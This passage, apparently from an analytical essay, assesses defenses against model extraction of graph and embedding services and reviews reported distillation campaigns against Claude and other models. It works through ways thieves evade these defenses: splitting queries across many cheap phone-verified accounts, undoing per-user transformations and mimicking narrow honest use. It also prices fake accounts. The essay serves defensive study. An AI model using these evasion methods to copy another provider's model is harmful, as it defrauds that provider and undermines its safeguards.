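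That result is surprisingly poor for the thief, because three shared queries are enough to undo an affine transformation of two-dimensional points when the answers are exact. Part of the difficulty may come from t-SNE, which can arrange the same nodes differently on each run, in which case no fixed remapping would exist.

A second test used embeddings, affine transformations and more accounts.

| Accounts | Hours of computing for the remapping | Copy's accuracy on ACM (%) |
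|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 6.15 | 70.7 |

The 17-point improvement is large, though Xu and colleagues call it marginal. The copy from 20 accounts was more than twice as accurate as the single-account copy. B4B's tests showed the opposite trend, probably because the thief in those tests had to divide a fixed number of queries among the accounts.

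The paper argues that the computing time would deter thieves, since remapping 20 accounts took 1,107 times as long as training the original model. But this ratio implies that training took only 20 seconds, so the remapping took about six hours and would cost about $3 at 50 cents an hour. The ratio might be much lower for a model that took weeks to train. A thief could also solve the linear equations directly, which should take seconds for embeddings of a few hundred numbers.

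The provider can't shuffle or mix class probabilities, because customers have to know which number belongs to which class. Xu and colleagues instead suggest identity checks by a trusted third party, computational puzzles, deposits of storage or cryptocurrency, and higher charges for queries that reveal more, as in calibrated proof of work. They tested none of these. Without such measures, a thief can evade ADAGE by splitting queries among accounts. If a thief divided the 226 queries on ACM among eight accounts, each could reach at most 29 of the 300 communities, and ADAGE would change fewer than one label in 3,000.

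### Communities and hash buckets

B4B's hash buckets come from random planes, so a provider can set them up without looking at any data. ADAGE's communities are based on the training data, with more centers where that data is dense. This approach depends on the owner's graph having groups in it and on customers' queries resembling that graph. A query unlike anything in the training graph still counts toward the nearest community.

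Xu and colleagues concede that some graphs have no clear communities. They point to modularity, which compares the share of links inside communities with the share expected if nodes linked at random. It is close to 0 for a graph without communities and approaches 1 when the communities are distinct. The defense worked on all six graphs, whose modularity ranged from 0.15 to 0.89.

| Graph | Modularity | Communities | Thief's queries per community | $\beta$ |
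|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.15 | 300 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Citeseer | 0.89 | 250 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Amazon | 0.74 | 150 | 3.8 | 80% |
| Pubmed | 0.77 | 300 | 4.9 | 90% |
| Coauthor | 0.67 | 300 | 8.6 | 90% |
| DBLP | 0.44 | 150 | 8.9 | 90% |

The ACM result is weaker evidence than it seems. The training graph had only 605 nodes, so its 300 communities contained about two nodes each on average, and coverage was close to a count of distinct queries. The researchers also chose $\beta$ after comparing the coverage of thieves and honest users, so its value rises with the number of queries the simulated thief sent per community, which a real owner wouldn't know in advance.

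It is unclear what the communities were on Citeseer. A random fifth of the nodes keeps about 4% of the links, which leaves 214 links among 846 nodes. Such a graph has at least 632 separate pieces. Louvain never joins separate pieces, so it would find at least 632 communities, yet the experiment used 250. The researchers presumably merged or dropped some.

This suggests that ADAGE doesn't depend much on real communities. For link prediction, Xu and colleagues grouped the embeddings of links with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the defense still worked. The owner of a text or image encoder could also cluster training embeddings this way instead of using random planes.

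Models trained on many graphs would be harder to divide into clusters, because the clusters would have to cover every field a customer might work in. They are also attractive targets. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied one from its embeddings in 0.07% of the original training time and lost only 0.15 points of accuracy on average.

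ADAGE counts a community as reached after one query, whatever its size. As a possible refinement, the paper scores community $i$ by

$$u_i = 1 - e^{-\gamma q_i/|C_i|}$$

where $q_i$ is the number of the account's queries in the community, $|C_i|$ is the community's size and $\gamma$ sets how fast the score rises. Coverage is then a weighted average of these scores, with more weight on large or dense communities. This would be kinder to customers who occasionally stray into other communities. But it could also be kinder to thieves. With $\gamma = 1$ and communities of 23 nodes, an account that sent one query to every community would have a coverage of 4% instead of 100%.

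### The first hundred queries

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, object that ADAGE needs a history of queries before it can respond, which leaves early queries unprotected. ADAGE adds a penalty from the first query and never blocks requests, although they describe it as blocking suspicious ones. Their objection still holds because the penalty is so small at low coverage.

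ADAGE does little against a thief who needs few answers. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, report a copy with 91% accuracy on the physics network after 100 queries, where earlier attacks needed about 5,000. In ADAGE's setting for that network, 100 queries can reach at most a third of the 300 communities, and even then ADAGE would change less than one of the 100 labels on average. *Dagger* (2026) also assumes a thief with a small budget, at most 5% of the size of the training graph.

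Any defense that starts with a low penalty and raises it with coverage has this gap, including B4B. It is less serious for B4B because copying an image encoder takes far more queries. A copy of the ImageNet encoder trained on 50,000 undamaged answers was still 25 points worse than the original on CIFAR10. An owner can narrow the gap by lowering $\beta$, but this harms customers with varied data.

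Wen and colleagues' own system, GraphRP, is stateless and protects models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. For each incoming graph, GraphRP computes a structural signature from the number of links per node, how tightly neighbors connect to each other, and the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. It then measures the distance from this signature to the nearest of five typical signatures from the training data. If the distance is large, GraphRP adds a disturbance inside the model's layers. This disturbance is trained on unrelated graphs to change the model's answer as much as possible.

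On MUTAG, a collection of molecules, GraphRP reduced the accuracy of one copy from 76.5% to 60.3%, while the best competing defense reduced it to 71.2%. The protected model's own accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.2%. On NCI1, another collection, it fell by 3 points, although the paper reports a loss below 2%. Wen and colleagues didn't test ADAGE. They call a direct comparison infeasible because one system keeps a history and the other doesn't, so there are no figures comparing how well the two protect a model.

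They also prove a lower bound on how much worse the copy must be than the original:

$$\text{extra loss} \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2\, \delta^\top I\, \delta\right] - 2M \cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

Here $\delta$ is the disturbance, $g$ is its strength (from 0 to 1) for a given graph, $I$ measures how sensitive the model's output is, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and TV is the total variation distance between honest and attack queries. The first term approximates an average loss, so it can't be much larger than $M$. The bound is therefore useful only if TV is below about 0.5. But GraphRP's detector ranks a random attack query as more suspicious than a random honest one over 91% of the time. This is possible only if TV is above 0.57, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in the paper's own experiments.

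GraphRP's main weakness is its assumption that thieves send unusual graphs. When 10% of the thief's queries came from the private training data, the copy's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 63.6%, still far below the undefended 81.7%. Wen and colleagues also tested a thief who trained a generator to imitate the structure of honest graphs. That copy reached 61.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defense, so imitation helped little. But they didn't test a thief whose queries were all real graphs of the kind the model was trained on. The 100-query thief sends nodes from the same network as the training data. Wen and colleagues leave extending GraphRP to single nodes for later, but even with that extension, its filter would probably disturb few of the answers this thief receives.

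## Fake accounts in practice and what they cost

Companies that sell chat models have reported copying campaigns that each used thousands of accounts. Verifying a fake account by phone can cost less than ten cents. B4B's tests used at most six accounts, and ADAGE's used at most twenty.

### Why a network can't count its members

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for each other without a central operator. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several computers in case one fails or cheats, but the copies offer no protection if those computers are one machine using several names. Douceur asked how a participant could detect this from messages alone.

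A service can test for fake accounts by setting a task that a single machine couldn't do alone, such as solving many puzzles within a minute. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that machine's resources can pass as $\rho$ participants. At the speeds Zakaria assumed for Anubis, a program written for speed computes hashes 100 times as fast as a browser, so one machine could pass for 100 people with browsers.

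Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to pass it under one name after another. Customers of an embedding service sign up on different days, so a puzzle at sign-up only limits how fast one machine can open accounts. A test of storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but it would take up most of every honest participant's disk.

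Existing participants could instead vouch for new ones. If five endorsements are enough, five dishonest participants can admit any number of invented ones. Even a single attacker with a weak machine can gain extra identities if participants run their tests at different times. Among 100 honest participants, the attacker could pass the tests of five under one name, then the tests of another five under a second name, and so on, until it has 20 accepted identities.

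Douceur assumed that messages always arrive, honest participants follow the rules and nobody can break the cryptography. These assumptions favor the defender, so real networks should be harder to protect. He concluded that without a trusted authority, the defense works only if all participants have nearly equal resources, are tested at the same time, and each need more participants to vouch for them than there are dishonest ones. He thought no large network could meet these conditions.

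An embedding provider is in a better position because it runs the service and can ask for any evidence. But that evidence comes from a phone company, a bank or a government, and is only as reliable as their checks. Douceur warned about this kind of hidden reliance, using the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur doesn't explain how to ensure that an authority issues each person only one identity. A provider probably can't stop people from getting extra identities, but it can try to make them expensive.

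### The price of a verified account

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive the code for anyone who pays. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) indexes these sellers' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, and what larger numbers of accounts would cost at those prices.

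| Country | One verification | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 | $80 |

The Russian price may no longer be available, because in September 2025 sellers suspended verifications registered in Russia after a new law. Prices vary by platform, from $0.08 for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer had to pay for failures too, the 21% success rate would raise the US price from $0.26 to $1.24 per working account. A paid API account also needs a payment card, which these prices don't include.

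If an account costs $c$ and can send $q$ queries before the defense becomes a problem, a thief who needs $N$ answers pays about

$$\frac{cN}{q}$$

for accounts. With 1,000 queries per account, which keeps B4B's noise negligible, 100,000 answers would take 100 accounts, or $26 at the US price. The shared queries for remapping would add about $13 at OpenAI's price for its larger text model.

Extra accounts also get around rate limits. A hundred accounts on OpenAI's free tier could send 100,000 requests in 12 hours, while one account would need 50 days. Free allowances make fake accounts profitable. Voyage AI's 200 million free text tokens are worth $24 at voyage-4-large's price, about 90 times the average US verification fee.

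### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented campaigns targeted chat models, which return text instead of vectors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models, or training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

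Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, though some accounts may have sent far more. An account that sent 670 queries to an encoder protected by B4B could fill at most 16% of the buckets.

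In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The table covers four companies for which Anthropic gives numbers of both accounts and exchanges. The last column is a rough average. For Zhipu, the table counts only exchanges that passed through one data-cleaning pipeline, but Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company over the same period.

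| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |

Moonshot's accounts sent an average of 56 requests each over the ten days. PRADA tests an account only once the account has more than 100 distances, so it would never have tested an account with that many requests.

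Many of the requests came from real people. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. It also says that Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude. A filter that judges each query alone is unlikely to catch this, because honest people wrote the queries. A company with its own search engine could do the same to an embedding service, using the texts its customers upload.

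Anthropic says SenseTime bought some of its data from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A per-user transformation would make such purchases less useful to someone stealing an encoder, because the buyer couldn't send shared queries from the original customers' accounts. But a reseller that runs its own accounts could send the shared queries and sell the results with its other data.

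The campaigns also differ from the theft that coverage tracking is designed to detect. According to Anthropic, a typical sign of distillation is a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, such as coding. B4B treats narrow use as a sign of an honest customer, so it would probably miss thieves who behave like this.

### Other companies' reports

OpenAI and Google also sell embeddings, but their disclosures concern the models that write answers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies used third-party routers and networks of unauthorized resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that had begun by early July. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands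 of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

In February, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. By September, Google was reporting coordinated campaigns of more than 100 million prompts. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* quotes Google as saying that attackers rotate their queries across thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

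The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say the companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Such checks could weaken B4B and ADAGE, since a thief who noticed the noise rising could abandon the account and open another.

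### Replies and criticism

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that US officials raised the issue with their Chinese counterparts in July. The Chinese officials called distillation a common technique and said they were willing to act if someone could prove theft. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also helped them progress.

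The numbers come from the companies that say they are victims, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Anthropic also has a political interest in the matter and used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign it disclosed in September. The agencies' advisory broadly supports the companies' claims, though it may rely partly on their data. The evidence that large account networks exist is stronger than the evidence for any single attribution, because several companies report such networks separately and the Cambridge index documents a market that could supply them.

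Other critics accuse the companies of hypocrisy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that Anthropic trained Claude on copyrighted works. A US court ruled that the training was fair use, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. This complaint is about fairness and gives no reason to doubt the reported number of fake accounts.

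### Which countermeasures would work for embeddings?

Anthropic says it recognized the February campaigns partly from shared payment methods, coordinated timing, IP addresses and information from other companies. An embedding provider could use these signals too, because they don't depend on what the queries contain. Anthropic also looks for near-identical prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. That check would be less useful for embeddings, since a thief can send ordinary photographs or paragraphs without repeating any.

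Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that newer measures cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Distillers value this text as training data, but customers can usually do without it, so Anthropic can show a summary instead. OpenAI takes a similar approach, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54% to 0.2% in internal tests on successive models.

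An embedding provider has no intermediate reasoning to withhold, because the vector the customer pays for is also what the thief trains on. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a provider could protect an encoder. They have also not been independently audited, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes, and they cover only Anthropic's own platform, so some attackers may have moved to other providers.

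Anthropic says its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests for every million honest ones. Since September 24, it has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. This works somewhat like proof of work, except that the provider receives the payment. Honest customers also have to pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake, and someone using a stolen card avoids the charge.

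KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts. For embeddings, two hours could be too late, because one account on OpenAI's first paid tier can embed 100,000 texts in 50 minutes. A provider that relied on bans would need much lower limits for new accounts. It would also have to keep banning accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations, and the campaigns continued.

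### Checking who the customer is

Mediafax reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms contain similar limits. These terms give a provider grounds to close an account, but they are unlikely to deter someone who signed up under a false name.

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it said fraudsters exploited most. Anthropic said in its September report that it can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. Under such a system, most customers would never have to show an identity document.

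The Cambridge prices give some idea of how much stricter checks add to a thief's costs. A verification costs 49 times as much in Japan as in the United Kingdom, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to photo ID rules and expensive SIM cards. But a thief can often register in a cheap country and use the account elsewhere, and even at the Japanese price, a hundred accounts cost less than $500. If a thief makes 1,000 queries per account, each account would have to cost $100 for the hundred accounts to cost $10,000. The index covers only phone codes, so it doesn't show whether checking identity documents would raise the price to $100.

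If accounts stayed at 26 cents, the provider would have to limit each to two or three queries to reach the same $10,000. The shop with 3,000 product photographs would then need more than 1,000 accounts.

Thieves can also avoid the checks. Anthropic reports that resellers use stolen API keys, which belong to real customers who may already have passed any identity check. Stricter checks would make those keys more valuable, and their owners could face the bills. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no visible connection to its owner. Such a company might well pass a check on organizations by appearing to be a legitimate business.

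Honest customers would give up some privacy. The provider would hold their identity documents as well as the texts and pictures they embed, and a break-in could expose both. The embedded material might include medical records or internal company files. Providers can already learn a lot about customers without identity documents. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers from the data attached to their requests, and PC Gamer quotes a user's worry that Anthropic can identify its customers fairly easily.

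Identity checks would also exclude some people, such as those without an accepted document or a registered company. Students and hobbyists might give up if approval took days. A provider could spare most of them by requiring identification only above a certain number of queries, but a thief could stay below any such limit by adding accounts. A thief would find it harder to avoid a rule that requires identification when several accounts share a payment card or send requests at the same times. But customers of an honest reseller might also be flagged under that rule, because their requests pass through shared accounts too.
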